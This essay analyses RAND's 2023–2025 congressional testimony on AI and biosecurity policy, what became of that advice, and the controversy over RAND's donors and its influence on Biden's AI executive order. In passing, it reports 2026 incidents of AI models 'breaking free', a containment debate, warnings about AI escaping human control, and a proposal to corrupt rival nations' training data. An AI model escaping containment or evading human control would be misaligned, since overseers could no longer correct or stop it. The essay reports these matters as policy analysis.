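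A CNAS (2026) study of rivalry and coordination between the United States and China advises officials to manage the tension instead of choosing unrestrained competition or unrealistic cooperation. That advice is sensible for most decisions, but if the best American model failed a serious safety test while a Chinese laboratory was three months behind, the president would have to decide whether to use those three months to fix it.

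## Testimony to Congress from 2023 to 2025

In 2023 RAND's witnesses asked Congress and federal agencies to start collecting information on which AI models exist and what they can do, because a president would need it to decide what to do about an unsafe model. In one case they also asked them to let outside assessors hold a model back. By 2025 RAND's advice to Congress was mostly to understand AGI and plan for it.

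Jason Matheny made four statements to Congress in the first half of 2023, Jeff Alstott made one that September, and Jim Mitre made one in March 2025. A footnote to Alstott's *Preparing the Federal Response to Advanced Technologies* (2023) explains that testimony "is not a research publication," though RAND's witnesses routinely draw on its research. Witnesses, including RAND's president, also speak for themselves. Their statements are therefore good evidence of what RAND's leaders wanted the government to do, but weaker evidence about the dangers they described.

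### Viruses and AI, separately and together

Matheny's first appearance in this period was before the House intelligence committee on February 28, 2023, at an open meeting with the heads of other research organizations. In *RAND President and CEO Presenting to House Permanent Select Committee on Intelligence*, Matheny (2023) treated synthetic biology and AI as separate threats. He said new biological tools might let a government, a group or one person build a virus that killed many millions of people, on purpose or by accident. AI, he said, might produce new cyber weapons and disinformation on an unprecedented scale.

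He thought intelligence agencies were poorly placed to follow either field because companies do much of the work, few of their experts have been involved in national security, and harmless projects look much like malicious ones from outside. His six requests all concerned intelligence, and none would have restricted American AI companies. He wanted agencies to give both technologies a higher priority, study foreign companies and laboratories, and write formal estimates of global trends. He also wanted them to get security clearances for hundreds of leading private-sector scientists, share secrets with technologically advanced allies, and prepare to publicize authoritarian governments' violations of norms and treaties.

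Eight days later Matheny testified before the Senate Homeland Security committee, where the other witnesses came from the Center for Democracy and Technology and Brown University (U.S. Senate, 2023). This time he connected the two threats. In *Challenges to U.S. National Security and Competitiveness Posed by AI* (Matheny, 2023), he listed "the design of advanced biological weapons" among the dangers of AI and asked for more spending on biological defense because AI might help design pathogens far more destructive than natural ones.

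He also made cautious proposals on regulation, asking officials to consider a regulatory framework for AI and to consider tracking where high-performance computing hardware goes and what its owners use it for. He proposed that agencies buying AI require safeguards against accidents and attacks, as well as watermarks that help people detect generated text and faked images. His other requests covered international standards, cyber defense, intelligence collection and temporary government jobs for private experts.

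Matheny cited sources for the American lead in AI, for China's goal of becoming the main center of AI innovation by 2030, and for Chinese and Russian work on military AI, but not for the claim about pathogens. The statement was only three pages long, but its footnotes supported the case for competing with China much better than the case that AI was dangerous.

### Stolen models and the case for a pause

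On April 19 Matheny spoke to the Senate Armed Services subcommittee on cybersecurity, which wanted to know how the Pentagon could make better use of AI. According to the Senate Armed Services Committee's *Hearing to Receive Testimony on the State of Artificial Intelligence* (2023), he shared the panel with Shyam Sankar, chief technology officer of the software company Palantir. Sankar told the senators to spend at least 5 percent of the budget on capabilities "that will terrify our adversaries."

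Matheny's advice focused more on keeping AI away from adversaries. In *Artificial Intelligence* (Matheny, 2023), he recommended strong export controls on advanced chips and chipmaking equipment, with licenses for harmless uses if the chips could be slowed down remotely. He wanted the Pentagon to make companies report large computing clusters, training runs and trained models under the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that gives the president powers over private industry for national defense. The Pentagon's contracts with cloud providers and AI developers would require *know-your-customer* checks, in which a seller verifies who is buying and why, and developers would have to protect their models from theft.

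He also proposed long-shot research on controls built into AI chips that would stop anyone from using the chips to develop a large model without safeguards. This was probably his most ambitious idea, since the controls would work even on chips smuggled abroad, unless someone found a way to disable them.

An open letter had called for a pause in large AI experiments the month before, and one of the senators raised such calls at the hearing. Matheny said in RAND's video version of *Artificial Intelligence* (2023) the strongest argument for a pause was that American laboratories needed to fix their cybersecurity before adversaries stole their models. He feared new cyber and biological weapons, which he thought would most likely come from stolen American models or models built with American technology. A pause for this reason could end once the laboratories were secure, even if no one had learned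 to control the AI.

Matheny wanted the United States to attract foreign talent, pointing out that China has more than four times as many people and produces twice as many master's students in technical fields. He also wanted the country to find ways to "slow down progress elsewhere" by attacking other countries' models, for example by corrupting their training data. This is hard to reconcile with the mutual promise not to attack AI projects that his RAND colleague Michael Mazarr later proposed, because China would have little reason to believe such a promise from a country that was corrupting its data.

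### Safety as good business

Two months later, Matheny made a commercial case for AI safety to the House science committee. He warned in *Advancing Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence* (Matheny, 2023) that a major accident could make the United States lose its lead in AI, much as nuclear accidents set back nuclear power. He said government standards and testing had helped American aircraft, cars and medicines win customers' trust, and could do the same for AI.

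These examples make the argument plausible but don't prove it. Safety rules also add costs and delays, and people who favor nuclear power often blame regulation as well as accidents for its slow growth. Whether testing helps an industry depends on how well the tests predict harm, and AI tests were still crude.

Matheny asked for risk assessments before companies trained models and for safety tests before they released them. He wanted more money for the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). He also wanted cash prizes for solving safety problems, because the government pays a prize only for results and small firms don't have to write a long application. He proposed research into designing agents that would "persistently follow a set of values in all situations." This was the closest he came, in four written statements, to discussing the problem of controlling an AI with aims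 of its own.

The statement doesn't mention biological weapons. According to the House Science, Space, and Technology Committee's *Artificial Intelligence* (2023), the other witnesses included a venture capitalist, the head of Hugging Face and the head of CSET, the think tank Matheny had founded. Each of Matheny's statements suited its audience, so differences between them don't necessarily mean his views changed from month to month.

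### Alstott's three stages

Alstott gave Congress the most detailed plan. On September 19 he told a Senate Homeland Security subcommittee that the government needed to follow an AI system through all three stages of its life. A developer first gathers thousands of chips, then uses them to train a model, and finally releases the model through a controlled website or by publishing it in full. He argued for oversight at every stage because nobody can stop a model from spreading once its developer has published it.

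| Part of the process | What Alstott proposed | Threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Hardware | Owners of large clusters report them, secure them and check the identity of anyone running a very large job | More than 10,000 advanced AI chips |
| Training | Developers and hardware operators protect models from theft and leaks, during training and afterward | More than 10^26 operations |
| Training and release | Independent assessors judge the risk before training, test the model during training and review it before release | More than 10^26 operations |
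| All stages | Companies and agencies share safety problems under a "safe harbor," usually meaning protection from penalties for what they disclose | None given |
| Making DNA | Sellers of DNA synthesis services and machines check their customers | None given |
| Making DNA | Suppliers screen genetic material for signs of a pathogen | More than 50 base pairs |

A company building a cluster of 20,000 chips to train a frontier model would report the cluster to the government and have assessors consider the risks before training began. If a test halfway through training showed that the model gave unusually good advice on making a pathogen, the assessors could hold the model back until the company fixed the problem. Fixing it then would probably cost less than after release. If a dangerous model got out anyway, a would-be attacker would still have trouble buying the necessary DNA.

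Matheny had suggested that companies report clusters of more than 1,000 chips. Alstott's higher figure fits the training threshold of 10^26 operations better. The best chips of 2023 could perform roughly 400 trillion useful operations per second. At that speed, 1,000 chips would need about eight years to reach the threshold, while 10,000 would need nine or ten months. Matheny's figure would have covered many owners who could not realistically train a frontier model.

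A fixed threshold becomes less useful as training methods improve. If the computing power needed for a given level of performance halves every eight months, then by the end of 2025 a developer could match the performance of a 10^26-operation model designed in 2023 with a tenth of the computing power, and no assessor would have to review the new model. Regulators would need to lower the threshold regularly or add one based on what models can do.

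Alstott compared the independent assessment to the Federal Aviation Administration's review of rocket launches. The assessment amounted to licensing, because a company could not release a model that failed. But he did not name an agency to run it or say how dangerous a model would have to be to fail. He also said the science of testing AI for dangerous abilities was still at an early stage, so assessors would have had to make very expensive decisions using poor tests. Licensing might have pushed companies to develop better tests sooner. Still, his assurance that oversight would not come "at the cost of U.S. innovation" went too far, since a company loses something when its model is held back for six months.

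### A claim ahead of the evidence

Alstott said AI might help spread biological, cyber and nuclear weapons, along with "progressively more general intelligence." He was most specific about biology, telling the senators that AI models were "already capable of assisting nonstate actors with biological attacks," from idea to execution, and that without safeguards a single person would eventually be able to start a pandemic that killed millions.

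He cited no study for this. The only source in his written statement is Matheny's June testimony, which does not discuss biological weapons. RAND had been running its first experiment on the question that summer. It published the results in January 2024 and found that chatbots made no measurable difference to the quality of attack plans.

Alstott's sentence can be defended if "assisting" includes giving any useful answer, and RAND's small experiment could not rule out a modest benefit. But senators probably understood him to mean that the AI of September 2023 made a pandemic attack easier to carry out, and RAND had not published a controlled test showing that. He may have known of classified or unfinished work that supported his claim.

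Witnesses can't always wait for the research, because a committee that invites them in September won't postpone its hearing until January. Alstott could have told the senators that models were giving troubling answers and that RAND was testing whether the answers helped. That would have been accurate and might have been enough to justify most of his six proposals.

### The same subcommittee two years later

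Mitre testified on March 25, 2025, before the Senate subcommittee that had heard Matheny's advice about chips and stolen models. Senator Mike Rounds, its senior Republican in 2023, was now its chairman. The two hearings are therefore fairly comparable, although the witness and the politics had changed.

In 2023 Matheny had asked for mandatory reports, customer checks and security requirements. Mitre presented his five AGI problems and proposed no new duties for AI companies. In his written statement, he asked only that officials use the problems to judge the next National Defense Strategy.

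He also used a different kind of evidence, relying mainly on his conceptual paper with Joel Predd. Like Alstott, he cited other testimony. For loss of control, he used what the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio had told another Senate subcommittee. But he was more cautious than Alstott, describing AGI's arrival only as plausible.

The Senate Armed Services Committee's *Harnessing Artificial Intelligence Cyber Capabilities* (2025) records the questions that followed. Rounds said the country could not slow down, or its competitors would get ahead. Mitre "wholeheartedly" agreed that the United States should stay at the forefront of AI. Senator Jacky Rosen, the senior Democrat, then asked how the government should develop benchmarks and guardrails without stifling innovation. Mitre thought benchmarks were crucial for learning whether a model could carry out cyberattacks or teach a nonexpert to design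 a biological weapon. He said "I defer to Government" on whether officials should regulate those risks.

This was a considerable change from 2023, when RAND's president had told two committees that they should require companies to report their training runs, and Alstott had proposed holding back unsafe models. Rosen had asked for policy advice, which RAND had often given before, though an analyst can reasonably leave political choices to elected officials.

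Mitre thought Pentagon officials paid too little attention to what AI might be able to do in two to five years, and he wanted them to work closely with the developers of the most advanced models. Government and industry had no regular place to discuss these matters, especially secret ones. He also told the senators to consider kill switches and ways to disconnect a model from other systems if it behaved unexpectedly inside a weapon.

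The setting probably explains part of the change. Representatives of two AI companies, Scale AI and Cohere, sat beside Mitre and urged the Pentagon to adopt AI faster. President Trump had taken office two months earlier, and Rosen noted that his administration worried that guardrails would inhibit innovation. A call for licensing that day would have had little chance of success. The Washington Times (2025) began its report with Mitre's "wonder weapons" and also covered his warnings about AI breaking out of human control.

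RAND's testimony had already addressed competition in 2023. Matheny's April statement that year proposed export controls, and in his spoken remarks he suggested ways to break other countries' models. Both ideas were more aggressive toward rivals than anything Mitre recommended. The larger change was that later testimony dropped the proposals to regulate American companies and focused on AGI and loss of control, which the 2023 witnesses had barely discussed.

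It is hard to call this a settled RAND position on the basis of so few statements. RAND (2026) lists 20 testimonies from June 2024 through early April 2026, on subjects from veterans' disability pay to undersea cables. Mitre's is the only one given to Congress about the risks of AI. In July 2025, RAND Europe made two written submissions that touched on AI, one to a British parliamentary committee about extremism and the other to the European Commission about cloud computing.

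### What became of the advice

| Advice | What happened | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Report large clusters and training runs | President Biden's executive order of October 2023 required it; President Trump revoked the order in January 2025 | Adopted, then reversed |
| Check the customers of cloud providers | The Commerce Department proposed checks on foreign customers in January 2024 but had no final rule when Biden left office | Stalled |
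| Assess frontier models independently and hold back unsafe ones | Companies agreed to voluntary government tests in 2024; Congress had not required them by August 2026 | Voluntary version only |
| Make developers protect their models | In December 2025 Congress told the Pentagon to write security requirements for its AI contractors | Partly adopted |
| Keep strong export controls on chips | Biden tightened them; Trump later loosened some | Partly reversed |
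| Build safety controls into chips | Members of Congress introduced a bill in 2025 to require location checks | Proposed in a weaker form |
| Screen orders for synthetic DNA | Biden tied federal research money to screening in 2024; Trump ordered a new version in May 2025 | Partly adopted, then reopened |
| Bring private experts into government part time | The Army made four technology executives reserve officers in June 2025 | Partly adopted |
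| Prepare for AGI | In December 2025 Congress told the Pentagon to set up a steering committee on future AI, including AGI | Adopted |

Many others were asking for the same things, so a match between RAND's advice and a later policy does not show that RAND caused it. The reporting rule took effect fastest because a president could impose it without Congress, and it ended just as fast when another president disagreed. A law would have been harder to pass and to undo. A 2025 California law still uses the threshold of 10^26 operations to define the frontier models whose developers must publish safety plans.

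The US government restricted sales of AI chips to China in 2022, before Matheny's testimony, and tightened the rules in each of the next three years. The Trump administration then withdrew a limit on exports to most of the world that Biden had introduced in his last days in office. Trump later said he would let Nvidia sell its H200 chip to "approved customers" in China in return for 25 percent of the profits, according to MeriTalk's *Witnesses warn Congress against AI chip sales to China*. US policy still restricts China's access to chips, but less than Matheny wanted.

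Sankar, who had sat beside Matheny when Matheny recommended part-time appointments, was one of the Army's four new officers. Policy on foreign talent moved in the opposite direction. In September 2025, Trump announced a $100,000 fee for new H-1B visas, which many American technology companies use to hire from abroad.

NIST gained a new role in testing AI in 2023, when the government created an AI Safety Institute there. In 2025 the Trump administration renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation and directed it toward national security risks and competition. The center can test models when companies cooperate, which is less power than Alstott wanted to give assessors.

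The requests to the intelligence agencies are the hardest to check because the agencies' priorities are mostly secret. In October 2024 Biden ordered a review of those priorities to improve the detection of foreign threats to American AI. But in July 2026 former officials told the House intelligence committee, the first committee Matheny had addressed, that agencies had not kept up with China's efforts to steal technology, as DiMolfetta (2026) reported in *Spies are targeting US AI labs, experts warn Congress*. That complaint is closer to Matheny's April warning about stolen models than to his main request to the committee, which was for more knowledge of foreign laboratories.

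Mitre's written request is nearly as hard to judge. The Pentagon published its new defense strategy in January 2026 and could have used his five problems as a checklist without mentioning them. The steering committee on future AI is closer to what he told the senators the Pentagon lacked, but it may not produce a usable plan.

After the break-ins of 2026, Congress returned to questions that RAND's witnesses had raised. Tucker (2026) reported in August, in *As AI models break free, White House works with firms*, that the administration was developing secret safety measures with AI companies and that lawmakers were criticizing its strategy as "ad-hoc." Alstott's plan would have set the thresholds and the order of the tests in advance, so that companies knew what to expect and outsiders could tell whether the government was following its own rules. Secrecy makes it harder for Congress to judge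 whether the measures work, though it may be justified for details that would help an attacker.

That same month, the FRONTIER Act, a major federal AI bill, was still waiting for a House markup, the session in which a committee amends a bill and votes on it. *Lawmaker pushes for AI containment language in FRONTIER Act* (Kelley, 2026) reports that Representative Suhas Subramanyam wanted to add provisions on containing AI because of the Hugging Face incident. For a September 30 hearing on attacks by AI agents, the Senate Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs Committee's *Rogue AI* (2026) lists witnesses from METR, RAND's partner on Canary, and from Apollo Research, a laboratory that tests models for deception. Three years earlier, Alstott had warned another subcommittee of the same committee mainly about people misusing AI.

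Some people doubt that the usual committees can respond in time. The Center for American Progress' *A Congressional Joint Select Committee on AI Is the Best Chance* proposes a single committee from both houses to deal with AI that automates AI research. RAND's witnesses had taken their 2023 proposals to four committees in less than seven months, and none had authority over all of chips, cloud providers, AI laboratories and DNA suppliers.

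## The dispute over RAND's donors and its influence on policy

Several proposals that Jeff Alstott made to the Senate in September 2023 appeared six weeks later in President Biden's executive order on AI. That December, Politico reported that RAND had helped draft the order in the same year it took millions of dollars from Open Philanthropy. RAND's critics have since made three accusations, often together: that donors chose its topics, that donors shaped its findings, and that its work on catastrophe crowded out concern about the harm AI already does. There is fairly good evidence that donors influenced the topics, but the evidence for the other two accusations is weak.

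### RAND's part in the executive order

In October 2023, Politico's Brendan Bordelon wrote about a network of AI advisers in Washington that Open Philanthropy helped fund. In December he wrote about RAND, in an article that VentureBeat summarized that month in *The widening web of effective altruism in AI security*. The Politico article described RAND researchers as key influences on the order's requirements and reported that Open Philanthropy had given RAND more than $15 million that year. It called Matheny and Alstott "well-known effective altruists" who had worked together in the Biden White House.

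Senator Ted Cruz, then the senior Republican on the Senate Commerce Committee, gave more detail in a letter to Matheny (Senate Commerce Committee, 2024). Citing Politico, he wrote that RAND's senior information scientist (Alstott's title) and other staff had given the White House "substantial" written drafts, especially for Section 4, which covers safety and security. Section 4 directed NIST to develop safety standards and required developers of the most powerful models to report on their training and safety tests, who held the weights, and how they were protecting them.

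Cruz claimed that the order adopted all six of Alstott's proposals to the Senate. The order did make companies report training runs of more than 10^26 operations, the same figure Alstott had used. But Alstott had wanted independent assessors who could hold back an unsafe model, and the order gave nobody that power. The order also set a higher threshold for reporting a computing cluster, equivalent to tens of thousands of the best chips of 2023, while Alstott had proposed 10,000.

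RAND has acknowledged that it helped with the order. According to Cruz, Matheny said so days before Biden signed it, and a RAND spokesperson later described the help as initial recommendations for some provisions. In 2025 a spokesperson said that Matheny had "no role" in the order, but that RAND's researchers had provided "technical expertise and analysis" when policymakers asked for it. RAND and Politico therefore disagree mainly about how much of the text RAND wrote, which could be settled by comparing RAND's drafts with the final order.

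Sella Nevo told VentureBeat that neither he nor RAND's Meselson Center had been directly involved in the order or aware of it. He said the order's rules on protecting weights came from voluntary commitments that companies had made to the White House months before his team's report on the subject. This is a good reason to doubt that the report produced those rules. RAND could still have influenced them, because Alstott and Matheny co-wrote the report, and Matheny had asked the Senate for similar protections in April, before the companies made their commitments.

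Other people wanted these measures too. Mark Beall, a former head of AI policy at the Defense Department, told VentureBeat in January 2024 that officials had been working on AI long before effective altruists "stumbled into Washington policymaking circles." He disagreed that those officials were being duped. RAND probably influenced the wording and some of the numbers in Section 4, but the White House might well have produced a similar order without RAND.

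The influence didn't last. Trump revoked the order in January 2025, and in December he signed another calling for "a minimally burdensome national policy framework," according to Mayer Brown's *President Trump Issues Executive Order on "Ensuring a National Policy Framework"* (2025).

### Doubts in the House and inside RAND

On December 14, 2023, the same week as Politico's article on RAND, three Democrats and three Republicans on the House Science Committee wrote to the director of NIST. NIST's new AI Safety Institute was about to fund outside research, and Nextgov's *House lawmakers press for transparency in NIST’s new AI grant funding* (2023) reports that the members asked for a briefing on how it would award the money. They wrote that findings in AI safety were "often self-referential" and that expert criticism had not improved them. They also worried about invalid tests and about research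 that companies kept secret.

The members expected anyone who received the money to meet the same scientific standards as other federally funded researchers, according to the Office of Rep. Valerie Foushee's *Science Committee Leaders Stress Importance of Diligence in NIST AI Safety Research* (2023). They thought that good tests of AI could take years to develop and that NIST should not rush.

That press release does not mention RAND. VentureBeat made the connection the following month, writing that Congress had concerns about a potential research partnership between NIST and RAND. The complaint about self-reference fits RAND's testimony better than its research. The only written source Alstott gave the Senate was Matheny's testimony. RAND's experiment on biological attacks, published a month after the letter, was much closer to what the members wanted.

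The Daily Beast's *The AI Doomers Have Infiltrated Washington* reports that effective altruists had taken key positions in RAND's leadership, which led some of RAND's own staff to accuse it of pushing the movement's agenda. The accusations alone do not show that RAND was doing so.

Marek Posard, a military sociologist at RAND, argued in Barron's that the debate between effective altruism and *effective accelerationism*, a rival movement that wants faster technological progress, was a "distraction" for AI policy. He told VentureBeat that both sides relied on a small group's assumptions about the world, while "there are very real problems today." Yet he defended RAND, calling diversity of thought its "secret sauce," and invited anyone to try to push an ideological agenda there, "because it is not set up to do that." Posard could publicly dismiss ideas associated with RAND's president, which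 counts in RAND's favor, though a fellow whose salary came from the gifts might find that harder.

### The political attacks

Cruz's letter, sent in September 2024, was much more partisan than the House members' questions about scientific quality. He accused RAND of helping the Biden administration censor speech and gave Matheny two weeks to explain RAND's part in the order and name the staff who worked on it. He also wanted a list of meetings, according to the Benton Institute's *Sen Cruz Sounds Alarm Over Industry Role* (2024).

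Cruz argued that RAND was close to AI companies that would benefit from the order. Some of his evidence was wrong or out of date. He called Open Philanthropy the charitable arm of OpenAI and Anthropic, but most of its money comes from Dustin Moskovitz and Cari Tuna. He also described Matheny as a current member of Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, a five-person body that can choose some of the company's directors. VentureBeat had reported eight months earlier that Matheny left the trust at the end of 2023.

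A better complaint for Cruz would have been that Matheny was still a trustee in October 2023, when RAND was advising the White House on rules for companies like Anthropic. Anthropic designed the trust to keep its members free of any financial interest in the company, so Matheny did not stand to profit. It is still awkward for someone to help govern a company while leading a think tank that advises on how to regulate it. It's less clear that the order favored big AI companies, since its reporting rules for training runs covered only developers that could afford enormous runs.

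In September 2025, Fox News' *Meet the ex-Biden appointee who could be major force* called Matheny a "doomsayer" who might obstruct President Trump's plans for AI. An unnamed former Defense Department official accused him of deliberately getting people who shared his fears into government and its contractors. The article's main evidence was a 2017 speech in which Matheny told effective altruists that government jobs offered "a lot of low-hanging fruit," that even fairly junior officials could have great influence, and that contractors and think tanks could influence the government from outside.

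The speech is good evidence that Matheny wanted effective altruists to take such jobs. RAND replied that he is interested in "encouraging talented young people to embrace public service," but left out that he was addressing one movement. Still, many movements urge their supporters to work in government, and a speech from 2017 can't show that RAND's later research was slanted.

The attacks then spread to effective altruism as a whole. Roytburg (2025) reported that David Sacks, then Trump's AI adviser, had accused a "doomer industrial complex" of turning people against AI. A defender of the movement laughed off the comparison to a cult, saying that such a cult would be saving 50,000 lives a year.

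In April 2026, the Washington Examiner's *Documents show how a tech-connected nonprofit shaped Biden-era AI policy* examined Matheny's time in the White House. Records released under the Freedom of Information Act showed that he had brought in Ben Buchanan from CSET, his former think tank. Open Philanthropy gave CSET $97 million between 2019 and 2021, almost all of CSET's funding. Buchanan helped design limits on chip exports to China, which Anthropic later urged the Trump administration to keep. Moskovitz was a major investor in Anthropic's first funding round.

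These connections are suggestive but loose. Georgetown University kept paying Buchanan's salary and the federal government reimbursed it, so taxpayers rather than the donor paid it. Many people with no ties to Anthropic also wanted export controls. Buchanan said he had complied with all legal and ethics rules, and pointed out that Trump had used the same hiring law to recruit AI experts. The episode happened before Matheny joined RAND, so it is evidence about his network but not about RAND's research.

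By September 2026 the Pentagon had joined the criticism of effective altruism. Forlini (2026), in *How ‘Effective Altruism’ went from fringe philosophy to Trump's AI villain*, quotes a Department of War post calling for "Americanism, not effective altruism," and a senior Pentagon official who called the ideology "dangerous." She describes the campaign as a way to discredit wider anxiety about AI before it leads to legislation. If that was the aim, it had not clearly worked, since 63 percent of Americans in a Politico poll thought AI posed at least a moderate risk of destroying humanity.

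RAND has reason to worry about this campaign whether or not it is a target. The defense secretary's office, the Air Force, the Army and other national security agencies supplied nearly 40 percent of its revenue in fiscal 2025, far more than any AI safety donor. If funders can influence RAND, the government can influence it more than Moskovitz can. RAND told Fox News in 2025 that much of its analysis dealt with key parts of Trump's AI plan, such as secure data centers and energy. Earlier that year, its witness before the Senate left the question of regulation to the government.

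Wealthy people also lobby against AI rules. Fortune (2026) reported in May 2026 that the Trump administration was about to embrace oversight ideas it had once rejected. Later that month, Kahn (2026) reported that Sacks and Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Meta, had played a key role in persuading Trump not to sign an AI executive order. If Open Philanthropy's connection to Biden's order is troubling, a chief executive lobbying on rules for his own industry is at least as troubling.

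### What RAND and its funder say

RAND's general defense is its system of review and disclosure. In *Research Integrity*, RAND promises to avoid "both the appearance and reality" of conflicts of interest through staff training, project screening and mandatory disclosure. Its funding disclosure goes further, describing the research as "free of commercial, partisan, and ideological bias" regardless of the sponsor, though no set of rules can guarantee freedom from bias.

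Besides the AI safety donors, RAND's list of funders includes the Charles Koch Foundation, which has very different politics. Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic appears among those that paid or gave RAND at least $100,000 in fiscal 2025.

These rules are designed for published research, but much of the dispute is about private advice. A draft clause that RAND sends to the White House doesn't come with a list of reviewers or a note on who paid for it. RAND could reasonably argue that officials asked for the help and were free to reject it. Nevo complained that Politico had used a "conspiratorial tone" to describe what RAND has done for decades: "It is literally what we do." That is a good answer to the suggestion that advising the White House was improper. But when a private donor supports the people who help write federal rules, the public has a legitimate interest in knowing about it at the time.

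Open Philanthropy says it gave the money to Matheny to spend at his discretion. *RAND Corporation — Emerging Technology Initiatives* dates the largest of the gifts for AI, $10.5 million, to October 2023. Biden signed the order on October 30, so that gift probably paid for little or none of the drafting, although the smaller gift in April could have paid for some of it. Besides the five gifts described above, Open Philanthropy lists one of $5 million from 2024.

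According to the Washington Examiner, Moskovitz moved his stake in Anthropic, reportedly worth about $500 million, to his charity in 2025 to avoid the appearance of a conflict of interest. He can't personally profit from that stake now, but some conflict remains because the charity would have more to give away if Anthropic did well.

### Whether donors chose the topics

Donors influenced RAND's topics mainly by choosing whom to support. Open Philanthropy made the October gift through its program on potential risks from advanced AI, on the recommendation of its head of AI governance grantmaking. It did not have to tell Matheny to study those risks. The Cipher Brief's *Meet The ‘Apocaloptimist’ of National Security* notes that he wrote a paper on reducing the risk of human extinction in 2007, 16 years before the first of these gifts to RAND.

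The Washington Examiner likewise argues that donors often support people who already agree with them, so a shared opinion doesn't show that the donor dictated it. The money still gives the donor's preferences more weight in policy debates. Someone equally talented who thought AI's main danger was unemployment would have had a harder time getting $10.5 million from a program on advanced AI risk.

Matheny also spent part of the October gift on other work, including China studies. So it is too strong to say that donors assigned RAND's studies, but the claim that they chose its topics is mostly right if it means that RAND would have done less research on AI catastrophe without their money.

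### Whether donors shaped the findings

Some of RAND's findings would have disappointed donors who wanted AI to look as dangerous as possible. Its first experiment found no measurable benefit from chatbots in planning biological attacks, and its extinction study found no plausible way for AI to kill everyone with nuclear weapons. RAND also expressed doubts about an AI takeover in its 2024 assessment, but the government paid for that study, so it can't show whether donors interfere.

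The experiment on biological attacks is the best evidence of RAND's independence, because it did not produce a positive result, which would have supported what Alstott had told senators four months earlier.

This evidence is limited because it depends on the assumption that the donors wanted alarming results, and a grantmaker trying to spend money where it does the most good might be glad to learn that a danger was small. Donors can also affect findings in subtler ways that reassuring studies don't rule out, such as by paying to train researchers who share their assumptions. Nobody outside RAND can count the studies it decided not to begin. VentureBeat found that all five researchers behind the interim report on model weights had strong ties to effective altruism. Nevo replied that until recently the movement was one of the main groups working on AI safety, so anyone with long experience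 in the field had probably encountered it.

Nevo's explanation is believable, but it also means shared assumptions are likely, so reviewers from outside the movement would be more useful for this research than for most. A direct test would give the same question and evidence to two teams, one supported by these donors and one not, and compare their answers. Without such a test, the fairest conclusion is that there is no good public evidence that a donor changed a finding.

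### Whether catastrophe crowded out present harms

Critics also say that the focus on extinction takes attention away from problems such as bias, misinformation and ordinary cybersecurity. Ian Bremmer, the founder of the political risk firm Eurasia Group, told VentureBeat that once people treat the end of the world as a realistic possibility, "every other kind of risk pales into insignificance." He said he had seen little interest among effective altruists in how normal use of AI affects society, and especially children.

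The complaint that RAND ignores AI's present harms doesn't fit its record very well, and it is hard to reconcile with the criticism that RAND exaggerates them. Cruz attacked RAND for doing too much work on misinformation, citing two Homeland Security contracts and an April 2024 RAND paper on how AI-generated content could spread falsehoods. Fox News cited RAND's warning that people were using chatbots as "pseudo-therapists," a concern about present harm, as evidence of Matheny's agenda.

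The White House's *Executive Order on the Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence* also listed fraud, discrimination, disinformation and the loss of jobs among the dangers. Section 4 was only one part of the order, which set out eight principles and priorities.

Most of the new money probably would not have gone to RAND's other AI research. Open Philanthropy's program on advanced AI was unlikely to give the same millions for a study of biased hiring software, so RAND did not have to give up such a study to accept them. But RAND's leaders have limited time with officials, and in 2023 Matheny and Alstott used most of theirs before Congress to talk about weapons, stolen models and competition with China. If these subjects crowded out others, they more likely did so in those meetings than in RAND's research budget. Counting RAND's AI publications and congressional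 briefings by subject, before and after 2022, would be a fair way to check this.
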